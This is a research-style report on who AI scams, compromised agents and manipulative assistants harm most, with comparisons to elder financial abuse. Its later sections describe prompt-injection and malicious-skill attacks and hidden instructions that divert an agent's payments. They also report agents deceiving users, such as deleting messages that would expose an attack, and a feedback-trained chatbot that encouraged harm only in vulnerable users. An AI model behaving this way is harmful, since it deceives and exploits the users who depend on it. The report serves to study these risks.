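An earlier experiment suggests that AI's advantage is mostly its lower cost. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* summarises a 2024 test in which software researched each target online and wrote them a personal email. These emails persuaded 54% of recipients to click, about the same as emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails. Human experts could already write emails this good, but paying them to write one for everybody was too expensive.

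Data from real scams are harder to interpret. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) uses Reddit reports of scam texts and finds that scams that need a reply, such as romance and wrong-number scams, rose sharply between 2022 and 2023. Chatbots became widely available in the same period, but so did ready-made phishing kits, so the timing alone can't show that scammers used AI.

There is even less evidence about voice calls. Squire cites a 2024 project in which Fang, Bowman and Kang built voice agents that carried out common telephone scams from start to finish. In The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in Asia, dupe more victims* (2026), the security researcher Julia Dickson describes real calls in which scammers imitate the voice of a child or grandchild who needs money. Neither source gives a success rate for automated calls to real targets, let alone rates for different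 groups.

### Is forced labour still cheaper than AI?

Gressel and colleagues found no gang that had automated a whole scam, or even the whole trust-building stage. All 34 insiders they asked about AI in late 2024 and 2025 used ChatGPT in their daily work, but mostly to polish, translate or draft messages that a person then sent. Fewer than 35% described trials of more automation, such as one worker using AI to chat with several victims at once. Insiders said the main obstacle to full automation was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a language model.

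Generating text has since become very cheap. In Squire's November 2026 test, the four cheapest models cost less than half a cent for each payment they obtained. At that rate, 50,000 short conversations, one for each person Koorimannil targeted in a month, would cost less than $250. Housing, feeding and guarding a worker for a month could easily cost more. A romance scam needs many more messages, though, and a model usually has to reread some of the conversation before each reply, so the savings on a long scam are less certain.

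AI voice models may have taken longer to become competitive with human workers. In an undated online comment, Heiding wrote that a worker in the Philippines on $2 an hour would still be more profitable than AI voice models, but he expected this to change in the coming years.

Gangs were still using forced labour in mid-2026. Neal Jetton, who leads Interpol's work on cybercrime, told reporters in February that he had seen no fall in trafficking to scam centres, although he expected gangs to need fewer low-level workers over time. PBS reported in July that the head of the UN's migration agency was seeing many more cases. AP found at least 25 compounds deep inside Myanmar that were built after a crackdown in late 2025. Gangs would have little reason to build them if software could already replace the workers.

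Cheaper AI could raise gangs' demand for trafficked workers before it replaces them. A worker who can chat with 100 people at once with AI, in languages he doesn't speak, is worth more to a gang than one who can handle five.

People also still take the victims' money. In all 145 interviews, insiders said senior specialists handled this final stage because it is short, needs improvisation and can ruin weeks of preparation if it goes wrong. Jetton likewise expects gangs to keep people to handle the money and coordinate with the money mules who move it. In July 2026, UNODC was still predicting that gangs would adopt agents that find victims and run scams more independently.

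As long as people handle the final stage of a scam, their time will limit how many victims a gang can rob of large sums. The gang will probably focus on those with the most money, including many older people, whose reported losses are already the largest. People with less money are more likely to face small scams that software can finish without human help.

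## What does elder abuse show about harm from a trusted helper?

A relative or carer who helps an older person with money often already has the trust and access that a scammer, starting as a stranger, has to gain. An AI agent that reads its user's messages and pays their bills has both too, so research on elder abuse is relevant alongside research on scams. That research suggests that people who depend on an agent and can't check its work face more harm than people who use one for convenience. But much of what drives a relative to steal has no equivalent in software.

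### How common is abuse by someone trusted?

According to *Unmasking Elder Abuse*, the World Health Organization defines elder abuse as a harmful act, or a failure to act, within a relationship of trust. In *Elder abuse prevalence in community settings*, Yon and colleagues (2017) combined 52 studies from 28 countries and estimated that 15.7% of older people living in the community had experienced elder abuse in the past year. Psychological abuse was the most common form (11.6%), followed by financial abuse (6.8%).

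Acierno, Hernandez and colleagues (2010) conducted a telephone survey of a random national sample of people aged 60 and over in the United States for *Prevalence and Correlates of Emotional, Physical, Sexual, and Financial Abuse*. They found that 11.4% had experienced at least one form of mistreatment in the past year. This figure includes "potential neglect", a need for help that nobody was meeting. Such neglect doesn't require an abuser, so some of these people had no helper to harm them.

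Newer worldwide estimates are higher but not clearly more reliable. GoodTherapy's *Elder Abuse* gives a pooled figure of 27.6%. The American National Center on Elder Abuse's *Elder Abuse Annual Research Compilation* (2025) lists a meta-analysis by Kitaw and colleagues in which the estimates range from 0.7% to 90.4%, so widely that an average means little. *Gender Differences in the Prevalence and Correlates of Elder Abuse* also reports that small studies and those that recruit whoever is easy to reach tend to find more abuse, so the higher figure doesn't show that abuse has increased.

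People in care homes depend on others for almost everything, and they report more financial abuse than older people in the community. *The prevalence of elder abuse in institutional settings* (Yon, Ramiro-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2018) found that 13.8% of residents reported it, about twice the community rate. In the same review, 64.2% of staff admitted to some kind of abuse in the past year.

Victims' own reports probably miss much of the abuse. *Unmasking Elder Abuse* cites Spanish figures in which 1.5% of dependent older people said someone had abused them, but 4.6% of carers for dependent older people said they had mistreated the person in their care.

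### Financial exploitation and fraud by strangers

DeLiema and Sommers (2025) distinguish theft by a "trusted other", such as a relative, friend, neighbour or carer, from fraud by strangers. Many statistics mix the two. For instance, *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* cites estimates that 5% to 17% of people aged 60 and over experience financial exploitation each year, but counts fraud as a type of exploitation.

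Peterson, Burnes and colleagues (2014), in *Financial Exploitation of Older Adults*, used a definition closer to theft by trusted people. They asked 4,156 people aged 60 and over in New York State about five things:

- stolen or misused money or property
- pressure to give up property or rights
- impersonation to obtain property or services
- household members who didn't pay their share
- destitution without the necessary help from family or friends

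In the past year, 2.7% had experienced at least one of these, and 4.7% had at some time. By comparison, Forensic Scholars Today describes a meta-analysis of 12 studies in which about one in 18 older people had experienced fraud or a scam over periods of up to five years.

Fraud by strangers therefore looks more common, but the comparison is rough. Some impersonators in the New York survey may have been strangers. Older people may also be less willing to tell an interviewer about exploitation by a relative than about fraud by a stranger. Both figures exclude people with cognitive impairment, who include many of those most reliant on a helper.

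*Elder abuse in South Africa* (2026) surveyed 490 households and found that 10.4% of older people screened positive for abuse. Of these, 78% reported financial abuse. Most abusers were relatives or other people the victim knew personally.

### When the guardian is the offender

Marti DeLiema, who also led the survey of known scam victims, compared victims of fraud with victims of financial abuse in *Fraud versus financial abuse and the influence of social relationships*. The paper describes 53 cases from a Californian centre that investigates elder abuse. Most victims in both groups did badly on tests of cognition and financial decision-making taken after the allegations. Medical records showed few differences between the groups in health or cognition at the time they lost their money.

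Fraud victims and victims of financial exploitation differed in who was around them. Fraud victims were less likely to have children and had fewer relatives nearby, and most had no trusted person helping with financial decisions when the scammer appeared. In the terms of routine activity theory, they lacked a guardian. Victims of financial exploitation had someone close to them, but that person was the offender. DeLiema notes that adult children may keep strangers away from a parent's money, but if nobody checks on the children, they have an opportunity to take it themselves.

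The study covered only 53 cases, all serious enough to reach a specialist centre, so it can't show how common either pattern is. The New York survey supports the idea that company can protect or endanger people, depending on who provides it. People who lived with a spouse or partner were 61% less likely ever to have experienced financial exploitation, but each additional household member other than a spouse raised the risk by 16%.

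### What raises the risk

Older people who depend on others for daily tasks are more likely to be financially abused. In New York, those who needed help with at least one task, such as shopping, using the telephone or managing money, had 1.69 times the risk of financial exploitation in the past year. Pooled results from several countries are similar, with odds of financial abuse about 1.9 times as high for people who depend on others. Most of these studies questioned people only once, so some of the dependence may have resulted from the abuse, which can damage health. But a Canadian study that followed people over time also found more abuse among those whose abilities had declined.

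**Cognitive impairment.** Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence of Elder Abuse and Neglect of Persons with Dementia*, describe people with dementia as at high risk of abuse. Someone who can't follow a bank statement will have trouble noticing that money is missing.

A helper can isolate a person as well as take advantage of existing isolation. In DeLiema's cases, offenders made victims feel powerless and emotionally dependent by limiting their contact with other people. Some scammers did this entirely by telephone.

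*Social Relationships and Elder Financial Victimization* (2018), from the US National Adult Protective Services Association (NAPSA), advises older people to strengthen close, supportive relationships before looking for new friends, because a new friend may turn out to be the offender.

GoodTherapy lists mental illness, drug or alcohol misuse, and financial dependence on the victim among the factors that make someone more likely to become an abuser. For example, a son who can't pay his rent has a financial motive that a well-paid daughter lacks.

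Poverty raised the risk in New York by 72%, whereas romance-baiting gangs drop people who have little money. A relative who already lives in the house doesn't have to spend weeks finding a victim, so even a small pension may be worth taking.

### How undue influence works

Some helpers steal in secret, while others persuade the victim to agree. Lawyers call this persuasion undue influence when it is excessive enough to overcome the person's free will and the result is unfair. In *Undue Influence*, Quinn, Goldman and colleagues (2010) studied the problem for the San Francisco probate court, which appoints people to manage the affairs of those who can't do so themselves. One of their cases shows how undue influence develops.

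1. **Gaining reliance.** An 80-year-old widower with dementia had a housekeeper who came once a week. She began to feed and bathe him although he didn't need it, and told him it would "preserve his strength".
2. **Cutting off other advice.** She turned him against his family, harassed the professionals who were helping him, and convinced him that only she cared about him. When his daughter tried to dismiss her, he refused.
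3. **Obtaining a decision.** He married her, and her name went on his bank accounts. She emptied them and left.

Social workers told Quinn and colleagues that the person receiving care often has the power at first, but the carer gains it over time. Some victims knew a helper was taking advantage of them but put up with it because they had nobody else to look after them, which one worker called "bartering".

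The researchers also reviewed 25 court files in which they or court staff had identified undue influence. The files listed 40 alleged abusers, of whom 28% were friends or neighbours, 25% relatives and 15% carers. Another 25% were involved in telephone or lottery scams, so strangers can use undue influence too. The most common tactics were playing on weaknesses (76% of cases), deception (68%), repeated requests (40%) and fostering dependence (36%). More than three quarters of the victims didn't acknowledge the abuse. In the files that showed how long the abuse had lasted, it was usually more than two years.

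### How courts and clinicians recognise it

Since 2014, California law has required judges deciding whether there was undue influence to consider the victim's vulnerability, the influencer's apparent authority, the tactics used and the fairness of the result. A judge can find undue influence without all four, according to *Undue Influence* (Quinn and Heisler, 2019). But an unfair result isn't enough by itself (FindLaw, *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code*). For example, a father may freely choose to leave everything to one daughter.

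Courts also look for signs of pressure. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District*, a California teacher who was neither old nor mentally impaired resigned the day after his arrest, when his superiors came to his home and urged him to. The court's list of warning signs included an unusual time or place, a demand to finish at once, dire warnings about delay, several persuaders against one person, and no independent adviser.

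Clinicians can miss undue influence if they test only memory and orientation. The social workers said that many victims scored normally on such tests but had poor judgement or little insight into their situation. More detailed tests can measure both. In the court files, 88% of victims had poor judgement and 88% had diminished mental capacity. But people who need a court to manage their affairs are more impaired than most, so the files can't show how often mentally sound people are victims.

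### Which parts of the comparison hold for AI agents?

The role of dependence in elder abuse carries over well to AI agents. Someone who lets an agent handle their bills for two years may forget which companies they pay and how to log in. This can happen with an honest agent, but it makes a bad one hard to replace. If the operator then raised its price or favoured its own partners, some users would accept this in exchange for the agent's help, much as some victims accept mistreatment in exchange for a carer's help.

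The closest human equivalent to an AI agent's access is a power of attorney, a document that authorises someone to manage another person's money or property. DeLiema calls these powers "easily abused". Their holder can often move money without persuading anyone, and so can an agent that has permission to pay. Undue influence is necessary only where the user must still approve the decision. Even then, an agent that screens calls and summarises email could keep other advice from the user, for example by leaving out a daughter's warning.

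Human helpers and AI agents also both work largely out of sight. Quinn and colleagues note that undue influence usually happens in private, without witnesses. Software can keep a complete record of what it does, unlike a relative who steals, but the record protects the user only if someone reads it. Some of the warning signs that courts use would also be less useful with agents. Activity at odd hours and the absence of an independent adviser would not look suspicious, because agents work at all hours and a person alone with a phone usually has no adviser present.

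The motives of people who abuse elders don't apply to AI agents. An agent doesn't need rent money, have a drug habit, or become exhausted by caring for someone. For it to cause harm, an attacker must corrupt it, its operator must have something to gain, or its training must be faulty. Rates of abuse by people therefore can't predict rates of abuse by agents. An agent that only handles messages and accounts also can't hit anyone or physically withhold a meal, though it could fail to order one.

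Users also have no family loyalty to an AI agent, which probably helps them. A mother whose son steals from her may protect him because she loves him or fears he will go to prison. She has less reason to protect a payment app, although some people become attached to companion apps.

### People who cannot manage without an agent

Someone who needs an agent to manage their affairs is likely to suffer more from a fault in the agent than someone who uses it to save time. Suppose two people's agents each start paying $60 a month for services their users don't want. One user reads her bank statement and cancels after a month, losing $60. The other has poor sight and also relies on the agent to read his statements. If nobody notices for two years, he loses $1,440.

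By this reasoning, the people most at risk are those who have trouble with money, shopping or the telephone. Trouble with these tasks raised the risk of elder abuse in New York, and agents are designed to take them over. Some of the added risk comes from helpers' access and victims' inability to check on them, which should also apply to agents. But some comes from helpers being overworked or needy, which agents should not be, so the 69% increase may be too high for agents even if everything else were equal.

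A relative can also misuse the agent. If a son sets up his mother's agent and keeps the password, he may be able to read her messages and move her money without visiting her. Her risk would then depend more on him than on the software, and his needs and their relationship would matter again.

An agent could reduce the danger for some people. A woman whose only helper steals from her might be safer if software paid her bills and the helper lost access to her account. Some people stay with a bad carer because they have no alternative, and an agent would give them one, at least for paperwork. The greatest danger is probably to people who can't check the agent themselves and have nobody honest to check it for them.

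## Who is harmed when a user's own agent is compromised?

So far, attackers seem to have aimed mostly at early adopters, especially software developers and cryptocurrency traders. These people give agents access to valuable accounts and install add-ons that strangers wrote. Being careful probably offers limited protection, because most participants in the main experiment on the subject noticed nothing wrong.

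### How the harm happens

If an attacker corrupts an agent's information, memory or tools, the agent can give its user a bad recommendation or act on the corrupted material itself. A user who is only recommended an overpriced hotel can still look at others, but if the agent books it, the user may not find out until the bank statement arrives.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, use the term "agent-mediated deception" for cases in which a compromised agent misleads its own user. They argue that such attacks get past people's usual defences, such as wondering whether an odd email is safe, because someone who has given an agent a job mainly wonders whether the job is done.

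*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that selective disclosure can change a person's decision even if every disclosed fact is true. A compromised agent could recommend a hotel for its sea view, which is real, and leave out the building site next door.

A compromised agent can harm people other than its user. In one scenario that Li and colleagues designed, hidden text in a CV makes an agent rank that applicant too highly. The employer may then hire the wrong person and a better applicant may lose the job, but the manager who used the agent may not be harmed. In another, an email agent sends an attacker personal information from other messages, and some of that information may belong to the senders.

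### How often do people notice?

Li and colleagues built a simulated workplace called HAT-Lab and recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant completed three of nine scenarios with an agent's help. The scenarios included choosing a job candidate, writing a medical report, judging a programmer's code and answering email. In every scenario, the researchers had corrupted the agent's information, memory or tools. In the travel scenario, for example, the agent added $10 to one company's fare so that a rival looked cheaper.

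The researchers later asked whether anything had seemed unusual and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Participants who had seen only a general warning at the start noticed something 8.6% of the time and correctly described the attack only 2.7% of the time.

The paper presents 8.6% as a share of participants, but the figure fits a share of tasks better. The tables list 183 people with this warning, who did 549 tasks in total, and 47 ÷ 549 = 8.6%.

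Before the experiment, 75.9% of participants said they often check what AI produces, but their checks may not have been thorough. One said, "I only checked the first few things if they matched". Others were concentrating on the task. Participants rated the medical scenario the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed the attack there only 7.3% of the time.

The experiment measured whether participants noticed attacks, not whether the attacks would have harmed them. Participants had no money or health at stake, and might check more carefully if they did. Some attacks also left little to notice, since the email agent deleted the messages that would have exposed it. Because every task contained an attack, the study can't show how often people would report something odd when nothing was wrong.

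The results also don't show how often attackers compromise agents. The researchers chose GPT-4o, which their attacks compromised 98.9% of the time, so that nearly every participant would encounter a successful attack. Newer models may resist more of these attacks.

### Do stronger warnings help?

Participants who saw a reminder beside each of the agent's answers noticed something in 20% of tasks. Those who got an alert that stopped their work when the agent produced something suspicious noticed something in 25%. The alert also raised the rate of correct descriptions from 2.7% to 17.2%.

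The alert helped most where the answer was easy to check. With it, the share of participants who noticed rose from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for web searches. The increases were smaller for travel (7.9% to 15%) and email (9.3% to 15%), where participants had more to check. These gains are rough estimates because only about 20 people did each task with the alert, so 15% is about three people.

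Alerts may help less in practice than in the study, because the researchers knew where the attacks were, whereas ordinary software would have to detect them and would sometimes raise false alarms. The paper's text describes groups of about 100 people for each type of warning, but its tables list 183, 60 and 60.

Warnings can also backfire. Participants who saw the stronger warnings but missed the attack often said they trusted agents more afterwards. Some took the warnings as evidence that the system was well made.

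### Do experts do worse?

Li and colleagues report an "expert's paradox", in which technical experts notice fewer attacks than other people. They attribute this to experts concentrating on the quality of an agent's work and assuming it is working honestly. The table compares the 119 participants who worked in information technology (IT) with the other 184. The task counts were calculated from the published percentages, at three tasks per person.

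| Warning | IT professionals who noticed | Others who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 6.8% (14 of 207 tasks) | 9.6% (33 of 342) |
| Reminder with every answer | 18.4% (16 of 87) | 21.5% (20 of 93) |
| Alert that interrupts | 22.2% (14 of 63) | 26.5% (31 of 117) |

The experts did slightly worse with every type of warning. With the notice at the start, they would have matched the others if they had noticed the attack in six more tasks. Li and colleagues give no significance test for this comparison. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.24, which means that if experts and others were equally good at noticing, a gap at least this large would still appear about 24% of the time. Across all three warnings, experts noticed the attack in 12.3% of tasks and the others in 15.2%, with a p-value of about 0.22. Even these tests overstate the evidence for a difference, because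 they treat three tasks by one person as if three different people had done them.

The two groups also did partly different work, because the researchers gave the coding and medical scenarios to people with relevant backgrounds. Experts may have done worse because they got harder tasks. The numbers within the coding scenarios are also tiny. When the task was to add software to a project, no IT professional noticed the attack, compared with 8.1% of the others (probably three people out of 37).

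The experiment suggests that expertise gives little protection, since a large advantage for experts would probably have shown up in the results. It doesn't show that expertise makes people more vulnerable.

### Education, age and trust

Li and colleagues also compared participants by ten other characteristics, across all types of warning. Four of the results are most relevant to who is at risk.

| Comparison | Noticed an attack | p-value |
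|---|---|---|
| Higher degree, or none | 4.64%, or 10.68% | 0.0028 |
| Under 35, or 35 and over | 9.43%, or 5.49% | 0.0307 |
| Past problems with AI (or unsure), or none | 9.52%, or 5.04% | 0.0112 |
| Low trust in the agent during the task, or higher trust | 23.19%, or 7.02% | Below 0.0001 |

"Higher degree" here means a master's or a doctorate. If none of the ten characteristics made a difference and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one p-value fell below the usual threshold of 0.05 (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). A common correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.005. The results for education and trust meet this stricter threshold, but those for age and past experience do not.

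The trust result looks the most impressive but is the hardest to interpret. Participants rated their trust in the agent's work in the same questionnaire that asked whether they had noticed anything odd. Noticing an attack would naturally lower their trust, so low trust may be a result of noticing rather than its cause. Trust in AI before the experiment made almost no difference in this analysis (8.21% for low trust and 8.33% for high), though a separate comparison in the paper finds slightly lower initial trust among people who noticed an attack.

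Education could matter because highly educated participants were more absorbed in the task, or because they were given different tasks. The finding needs to be replicated, partly because the paper's totals don't agree. The rates by education and age imply that participants noticed 75 attacks, while the rates by type of warning imply 128. Perhaps one analysis left out the "unsure" answers.

The age result provides almost no evidence about old people, because only 20 of the 303 participants were 55 or over, and more than half of the group aged 35 and over were under 45. The studies of scams in old age don't provide that evidence either, because they tested how people respond to strangers, not to their own software.

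### Who delegates the most?

Software professionals use agents the most. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions agents take with tools, while other fields, such as sales, finance and customer service, account for no more than a few per cent each. The data cover only Anthropic's models, and they overstate programming somewhat because a single programming job can involve many small actions. But they are consistent with Stein, who also notes that people in richer countries use agents more.

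Programmers also spend a lot of time with their agents. Anthropic says that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. New users let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who have used it 750 times. Experienced users still pay attention, though, and interrupt the agent more often than beginners do, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. Interrupting may catch an agent that is doing a job the wrong way, but HAT-Lab suggests that people often miss an attack even when they can see the result.

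Across Anthropic's business customers, a person seems to be involved in some way in 73% of agents' actions, and only 0.8% of actions look irreversible. These figures are reassuring about ordinary mistakes but less so about theft, because a single action is enough to send a password to an attacker.

**Office staff** who use agents are harder to count. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) compared about 888,000 sets of instructions written for agents with the tasks in 748 occupations. Among jobs that require a bachelor's degree or less, better-paid jobs matched the instructions more closely, but among jobs that require a higher degree, the best-paid matched less closely. The instructions came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so they show what kinds of work early adopters automate, but not how many office workers use agents.

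Office use of agents will probably grow as adoption spreads. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that in countries where people use Anthropic's models more, programming makes up a smaller share of use, while education, office work and the arts make up a larger share. The pattern was noisy, and the report covers chatbot conversations as well as agents. An office worker's agent may handle customers' records or an employer's contracts, so an attack on it could harm people who have never used an agent.

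**Early adopters of personal agents** give them access to their private lives. By October 2026, large companies were selling such agents, including Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, to the general public. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the security expert Hed Kovetz says personal assistants can read email, order goods and pay bills. He would like this help but doesn't trust any agent on sale with his email or bank details.

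These adopters are probably younger than average. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which 31% of Americans aged 18 to 29 used a chatbot every day, compared with 7% of those aged 65 and over. Chatbot use is an imperfect measure of who would give an agent a bank password, but people who never use chatbots are unlikely to have an agent.

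None of these figures include people who rely on agents because of a disability or low digital skill. There may be few of them so far, but each could lose a lot. Someone who can't check an agent's payments may lose money for months, as can happen with a dishonest human helper.

### What real attacks show

The best-documented attacks involve OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that became popular in early 2026. According to *ClawdPwned*, thousands of people connected it to sensitive accounts, including workplace chat, social media and financial accounts. Users can also install add-ons, called skills, and an attacker who publishes a malicious skill could steal credit card numbers or cryptocurrency wallet passwords from users who install it.

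Attackers soon published such add-ons. Researchers found more than 230 of them between 27 January and 1 February 2026, according to *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) by ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team. The add-ons posed as useful tools, such as programs that trade cryptocurrency automatically or manage social media accounts. They came with convincing instructions that tricked users into installing harmful software, so the attackers were deceiving users as well as their agents. OECD's *Malicious AI Agent Skills Turn OpenClaw Into Malware Delivery Platform* (2026) classifies the harm as real rather than possible because the add-ons stole data.

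A later campaign was harder to guard against because a user who inspected the add-ons early on would have found nothing wrong. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described attackers who published harmless copies of legitimate add-ons, waited until enough people had installed them, and then added instructions to steal passwords and access keys. The public registry's operators later removed the malicious add-ons they knew about, but anyone who had already installed one still had to delete it.

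One family of these add-ons had more than 1.7 million installations. One person can install several add-ons, or the same one several times, so this isn't the number of victims. Zenity Labs, the security company that found the campaign, couldn't say how many people were harmed. The stolen material included keys to cloud services and databases, which mostly belong to programmers and their employers.

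Some criminals offer a fake agent instead of compromising a real one. *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a supposed trading agent that replaces the cryptocurrency wallets in a victim's browser with copies that send the wallet passwords to the attackers. This is closer to an ordinary scam, but it again targets people who trade cryptocurrency and are willing to try new AI tools.

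These reports cover what attackers wanted in more detail than who lost money, and none breaks victims down by age, income or skill. Attackers may have targeted programmers and traders mainly because those were the people using agents at the time. If millions of other people connect an agent to their bank, attackers will have a reason to target them too.

### Agents that are fooled while shopping

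An agent can also cost its user money without anyone breaking into an account. Many websites use "dark patterns", designs that steer visitors into choices they didn't intend, such as a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel. *DECEPTICON* (2025) tested these designs on web-browsing agents. The designs steered agents more often than people, and they worked better on larger models and models with stronger reasoning.

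Human supervision doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared agents, people, and people working with agents on 16 types of dark pattern. Agents often failed to recognise the trick, and even when they did, they tended to prioritise finishing the task. People were tricked for different reasons, such as habit and mental shortcuts. Pairing people with agents introduced new weaknesses instead of simply combining the strengths of both.

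Other researchers have tested agents that deal with sellers directly. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which agents for customers bought meals and building work from agents for businesses. They measured how well each customer did:

*benefit = value of the order × fit − price*

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items, so a meal that costs $10 on average is worth $20 to the customer. A customer who pays $8 for the right meal gains $12, and one who pays $13 gains $7. A customer who pays $13 for a meal at a restaurant without the outdoor seating they asked for loses $13.

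The agents often took the first acceptable offer. In a test of offer order, they chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and almost never the third. A dishonest seller could therefore gain by answering fast. Giving agents more search results made their choices worse, perhaps because more unsuitable offers then arrived early.

Some sellers in the simulation also used invented awards, fake customer reviews, frightening claims about competitors or hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics, and GPT-4.1 resisted most. GPT-4o and two smaller models that anyone can download were much easier to manipulate, and hidden instructions often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest seller. Newer models have replaced most of the ones tested, so the exact rates are out of date.

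Surprisingly, more capable models did better against dishonest sellers but worse against dark patterns. Perhaps they are better both at recognising suspicious claims and at completing whatever steps a website gives them. If so, a more capable agent will protect its user against some tricks but not others.

### Do people with weaker agents notice that they lose?

For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let agents buy and sell their belongings, including a snowboard and a broken bicycle. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents negotiated with one another and didn't check with the employees before agreeing to a deal.

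The researchers ran the market four times at once, and only one version led to real exchanges. In two of the others, they randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, on average, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more than one with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. Both gaps were more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $20. Opus sold the broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

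Participants rated the fairness of their deals on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Participants also saw what their agents had bought and sold in each version of the market, without being told which model had done it. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results. That split could easily be chance, and a larger study might find that people notice a difference.

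The weaker agents in this market bargained less well, but nobody was trying to cheat, so this wasn't manipulation. Businesses that want to exploit weak agents could widen the gap, and customers might be just as unaware of it. Even with the gap in this experiment, someone whose agent overpaid by $2.45 on each of 200 purchases a year would lose $490 annually.

If better models continue to cost more, the people who lose this money will mostly be those who can't afford them or don't know that the difference matters. Better instructions may not make up for a weaker model. Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, and this made no clear difference to what they paid or received.

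## Which users does a manipulative assistant or companion affect most?

A manipulative assistant or companion probably does the most harm to people who turn to it in distress and have come to depend on its judgement or affection. The best evidence comes from real conversations, but it shows only correlations. Many children and lonely adults use these systems for emotional support, and it is still unclear how much this harms them. There is little direct evidence about older people beyond individual cases and tests of how models reply.

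### How training can teach a model to target vulnerable users

Companies usually train models on ratings from paid reviewers, but they also have reasons to use customers' ratings, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which are free and seem to show what customers want. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what could happen when models are trained on this kind of feedback.

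The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, act as a therapist. Other language models played the users, writing each user's background and opening message, which might describe an urge to take drugs or steal, and then deciding whether that user would give the reply a thumbs-up. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the replies users had liked and away from those they had disliked. When every user rewarded encouragement, within a few rounds the chatbot began to encourage violence, theft and drug use.

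In a follow-up test with more realistic users, only 2% rewarded the therapy chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, and their backgrounds hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on it. The other 98% preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to tell the two groups apart and encouraged harmful behaviour only in the 2%. It did this even when the backgrounds didn't describe anyone as gullible, so any clue to who will reward harm may be enough for a chatbot to target them.

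A chatbot can learn to treat vulnerable users differently without anyone telling it to look for them. Suppose it talks to 100 users, of whom 98 give a thumbs-up only for sound advice and 2 only for encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice earns 98 thumbs-up, encouraging everyone earns 2, and giving each user what that user will reward earns 100. Training favours whatever earns the most approval, so it pushes the model towards the third approach, even for a gain of only two ratings over the first.

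This behaviour is hard to detect and prevent. A random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none of the 2% (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The model scored about the same as before training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing in ordinary safety data barely helped, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings but could backfire. For example, a booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but began to talk users out of their trips.

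The experiment had no real users, and the researchers decided who would reward harm. It shows that a model can learn during training to identify such people if they exist and can be recognized, but it doesn't show how many there are. Models trained only on paid reviewers' ratings have less opportunity to learn this, because they usually have no information about the reviewer.

A similar experiment on real people would be unethical, so later evidence is less direct. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it because it flattered users excessively. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The incident shows that users' ratings can push a commercial model in a harmful direction, but it doesn't show targeting, because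 the flattery wasn't limited to vulnerable users.

Models that remember their users could have more information to manipulate them with than the simulated therapist had. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model that learns a person's biases and emotional vulnerabilities could find the appeals most likely to overcome that person's resistance. This warning describes a possibility and is not evidence that models do this.

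### What 1.5 million real conversations show

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. A Claude model rated each relevant conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions, on a scale from none to severe. It also rated four characteristics that the researchers expected to raise the risk.

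| Characteristic | What a severe case looks like | Conversations rated moderate or severe |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis or in danger | 31,222 |
| Attachment | The user no longer knows who they are without the AI | 4,150 |
| Reliance | The user can't get through the day without the AI | 3,850 |
| Deference to authority | The user submits completely to the AI's judgement | 539 |

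The more severe each characteristic was, the more often the conversation could distort the user's beliefs, judgements or actions. The more severe of these risky conversations also more often showed signs of actual harm, such as a user who had adopted a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted. Deference and attachment were most strongly linked to actual harm. But vulnerability was far more common, so vulnerable users could account for more of the total harm even if each faces a lower risk.

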